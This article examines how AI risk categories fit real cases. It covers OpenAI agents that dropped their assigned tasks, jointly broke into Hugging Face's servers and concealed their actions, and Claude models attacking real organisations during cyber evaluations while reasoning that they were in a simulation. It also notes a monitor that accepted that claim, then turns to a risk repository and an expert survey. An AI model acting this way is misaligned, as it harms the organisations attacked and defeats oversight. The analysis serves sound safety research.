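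In its announcement, the panel says that three conditions for losing control came together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. It does not declare that OpenAI lost control. The panel considers neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson, but it is more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Better isolation would address the security problem but not the effects of training.

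The EU Code's definition has no equivalent of "constrain". OpenAI could modify the model or shut it down as soon as it knew what was happening, but it had failed to direct the agents, which had abandoned their assigned tasks to attack another company together. The incident meets the definition if losing any one of these three abilities is enough, but not if a provider must lose all three.

None of the three definitions specifies whether the ability to stop agents counts as control when nobody knows they need to be stopped. OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any moment between 11 and 19 July, but it didn't know that it needed to. Whether an investigator concludes that OpenAI kept control will depend on whether they consider its ability to stop the agents or what actually restrained them.

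A strict definition usefully describes the outcome that people most want to avoid, but it gives little warning, because a case meets it only once recovery is nearly hopeless. A looser definition includes warning signs but may also include trivial failures. A count of loss-of-control incidents for 2026 could therefore be zero under one definition and above zero under another. The difference between the definitions probably doesn't come from rival schools of thought, since Yoshua Bengio had a leading part in all three documents.

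Bengio and colleagues argued in February that current systems could not cause a loss of control, and one of their reasons was that these systems lost track of long tasks. The incident also weakens that reason. The agents kept up their attack for days, partly because each could pick up where another had left off.

### Anthropic changes its diagnosis

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In three incidents, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. Each model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with the firm that built the tests.

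The models behaved differently when they met signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems, and kept concluding that it was in a simulation.
- An internal research model broke into one company's application, worked out that the target was real and stopped.

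Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. On this reading, the models had followed instructions under a mistaken assumption about where they were.

On 9 September Anthropic withdrew that diagnosis. It now saw two forms of misalignment: recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. The company also reported a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

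The strongest evidence came from reruns in which Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original attack and edited what it saw to make it more obvious that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but mostly kept attacking, and stopped only when the signs of a real system were unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the history of the attack, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

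The events were the same in September as in July, but Anthropic had changed its view of what the model believed. It admitted that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. Developers have the same trouble establishing a user's intent, but investigators can replay the moment when a model made its decision under different conditions, which they can't do with a person. Investigators can still be misled. One of Anthropic's newer monitors read Mythos 5's reasoning, accepted that the attack was taking place in a simulation and would have let it pass.

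Both diagnoses can be partly right, since Anthropic thinks that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. But a connection left open by mistake can't explain another case. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a test of its own, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

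The Anthropic incidents make a weaker case for loss of control than the one at OpenAI, whichever definition one uses. Each run involved a single agent working on its assigned exercise, and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate, hide evidence or evade oversight. The instructions did not say which systems were off limits. Nobody tried and failed to stop the agents, but nobody was watching closely enough to try, and the January incident came to light only in August.

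### How researchers have coded 1,725 risks

A single incident can show that a category fits badly, but not how often this happens. The MIT AI Risk Repository is larger in scale, but it catalogues risks that people have written about rather than events. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues extracted 1,725 risks from 74 existing classifications, according to the March 2026 text of *The AI Risk Repository* (2024). The database started in August 2024 with about 770 risks from 43 documents (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025) and reached its fourth version in December 2025.

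Slattery and colleagues coded each risk by cause where the source gave enough detail, which it did for 1,480 of them.

| Question | Results |
|---|---|
| Who or what causes the risk? | AI 42%; humans 38%; both together, or unclear 21% |
| Is the outcome intended? | Intended 35%; unintended 35%; not specified, the remainder |
| When does it arise? | Before deployment 13%; after deployment 62%; both, or unclear 25% |

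They also sorted risks by subject into seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. The domains divide into 24 subdomains. The average document covered eight of these, and the most thorough covered 20.

These percentages measure how much attention writers have paid to each risk. A risk that 50 documents mention takes up more of the database than one that three mention, regardless of which is more dangerous. The Hugging Face incident illustrates this. It arose before deployment, a stage that accounts for only 13% of the coded risks, and grew through cooperation between agents, which 7% of the documents cover.

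The causal questions are also hard to answer for this incident. The cause was AI and the timing was before deployment, but the intent is unclear. Slattery and colleagues call a risk intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. The agents expected to get into Hugging Face's servers, but OpenAI didn't expect them to, so the answer depends on whose goal the person classifying the incident considers. The incident's subject could be classified as AI pursuing its own goals, multi-agent risks or cyberattacks.

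A good test of a classification scheme is whether two people working separately put the same case in the same category. Simple agreement can be misleading because some of it happens by chance. Suppose two reviewers each label 70 of 100 incidents as malfunctions and 30 as misuse. If they assigned those labels at random, they would still agree on about 58 cases, because 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the possible improvement on chance they achieve. If they actually agree on 80 cases, kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which would be a mediocre result for a scheme that carried legal consequences.

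Slattery and colleagues have not yet run such a test with outside coders, and they acknowledge that having two people extract and code every risk would have reduced errors. Their percentages could therefore change if another team repeated the work. Anthropic classified the same three recent incidents in two different ways within six weeks, which gives some reason to expect disagreement.

Some researchers start from incidents instead. According to the repository's December update, Li and colleagues built a classification from 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI, sorting them by the harm, how it came about and who experienced it. This bases the categories on real events, but it leaves out harms that have not been reported or have not yet happened.

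### What 272 experts ranked highest

The repository does not record how likely or severe each risk is. To estimate this, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts about the repository's 24 subdomains in late 2025 (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The survey ran for three rounds and used the *Delphi method*, in which participants give ratings and reasons anonymously, read what the others wrote and may then revise their answers.

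The experts rated severity over the next five years from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These five risks came out on top if governments and organisations carried on as before:

| Risk | Average severity | Estimated chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
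| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The order means little, because only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth. But the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. When they assumed "pragmatic" countermeasures, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. Saeri and colleagues did not specify the countermeasures, so each expert may have imagined different ones.

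The threshold for a catastrophe makes these numbers look more alarming than they otherwise might, because an expert could have had in mind either a million deaths or a $100 billion loss, which is far less extreme. Forecasting tournaments that used a much higher threshold, around 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Saeri and colleagues present their own percentages as a summary of expert beliefs, not as measured frequencies.

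The categories also overlap too much for the results to be combined. An AI-designed pandemic could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems, causes harm through other risks on the list. The experts may therefore have counted the same disaster several times. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, but this calculation doesn't work for overlapping risks. The study did not ask the experts for an overall probability.

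The experts disagreed about which three risks worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% of the experts chose it, compared with the 12.5% expected for each risk if everyone had chosen at random. Over-reliance on AI ranked eighth among these choices but 20th for severity. This may be because the experts rated severity only for risks in their own field, whereas everyone chose their top three from the full list.

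The experts agreed much more about who is exposed and who should act. They judged the users of AI and the wider public most vulnerable to nearly every risk, and gave most of the responsibility to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. Agreement was still strongest at the extremes. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings but only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones.

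### Chains, slow harms and missing risks

The overlaps in the expert survey point to a common objection that separate categories hide how one risk leads to another. At OpenAI, training had rewarded some forms of cheating, which may have made the agents more likely to cheat in the test. Their cheating became a break-in, during which they copied private data into a public dataset. A criminal who found that data could have turned a malfunction into misuse. A register with one line for each category would list these as four unrelated problems.

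Slattery and colleagues accept that their repository doesn't capture interactions between risks, which some newer schemes try to do. Chin's scheme, summarised in the December update, describes a catastrophic risk by seven attributes, including intent and reach, and then traces the steps that lead to the harm. The EU Code addresses interactions in a more limited way, by treating a risk's ability to trigger others as one sign that it is systemic.

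Nobody could trace every chain, though. Among 24 subdomains, there are 24 × 23 = 552 ways for one risk to lead to another, and 12,144 chains of three. Categories are still needed to find cases and decide who should look at them. The objection is valid against people who stop once they have assigned a category. An investigator would make this mistake if they labeled the Hugging Face incident a "malfunction" and never asked what the training had rewarded.

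Another complaint is that the schemes give more weight to sudden disasters than to harm that builds up gradually. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones, in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society until it can't recover. Jan Kulveit and colleagues call a related process *gradual disempowerment*. Saeri and colleagues summarise an argument of this kind: ordinary people have power partly because economies, states and cultures need their labour, thinking and consent. If AI can replace all three, strikes, consumer choices and votes may lose their force, even if no AI system ever disobeys an instruction.

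The official documents support much of this complaint. California's threshold applies to a single incident, developers have no tests for a decline in human autonomy, and the Safety Report's main discussion of loss of control concerns systems that actively undermine that control. The experts in the Delphi study were less one-sided and ranked concentration of power second among their top concerns, although a five-year horizon is poorly suited to measuring a process that might take decades.

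Defenders of the present emphasis can reply that slow harm leaves time to respond, whereas an engineered pandemic may not. That is a good reason to prepare for pandemics first. It is less reassuring about gradual disempowerment, because the argument is that it would weaken voting and bargaining, which people would normally use to respond. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether societies would notice the decline while they could still reverse it. Capability tests can't determine that, but regular figures on wages, market concentration and how often officials overrule AI recommendations might help.

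The last objection is that leaving out bias or the environment is a political choice presented as a technical one. The 2026 Safety Report dropped its separate sections on both when it narrowed its scope to emerging risks. Yet the experts in the Delphi study gave environmental harm a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe even with countermeasures, the same as weapons and cyberattacks. Their estimate may be too high, but it is evidence against assuming that the environment is obviously a lesser concern.

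Omission alone is weak evidence of a political motive, since the average document in the repository leaves out 16 of the 24 subdomains. The evidence is stronger when the stated reason for leaving out one risk would also exclude some that remain. The Safety Report could be challenged on this point, since it kept scams but dropped bias. The White House's instruction to NIST is a clearer case of a political choice.

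The choice of measuring scale can also exclude a risk. Saeri and colleagues asked experts about the welfare of AI systems, which only 3% of the repository's documents mention. But their severity scale listed harms to people and institutions, but not to AI systems. The experts found the question so hard to interpret that the researchers left the answers out of the study's main charts.
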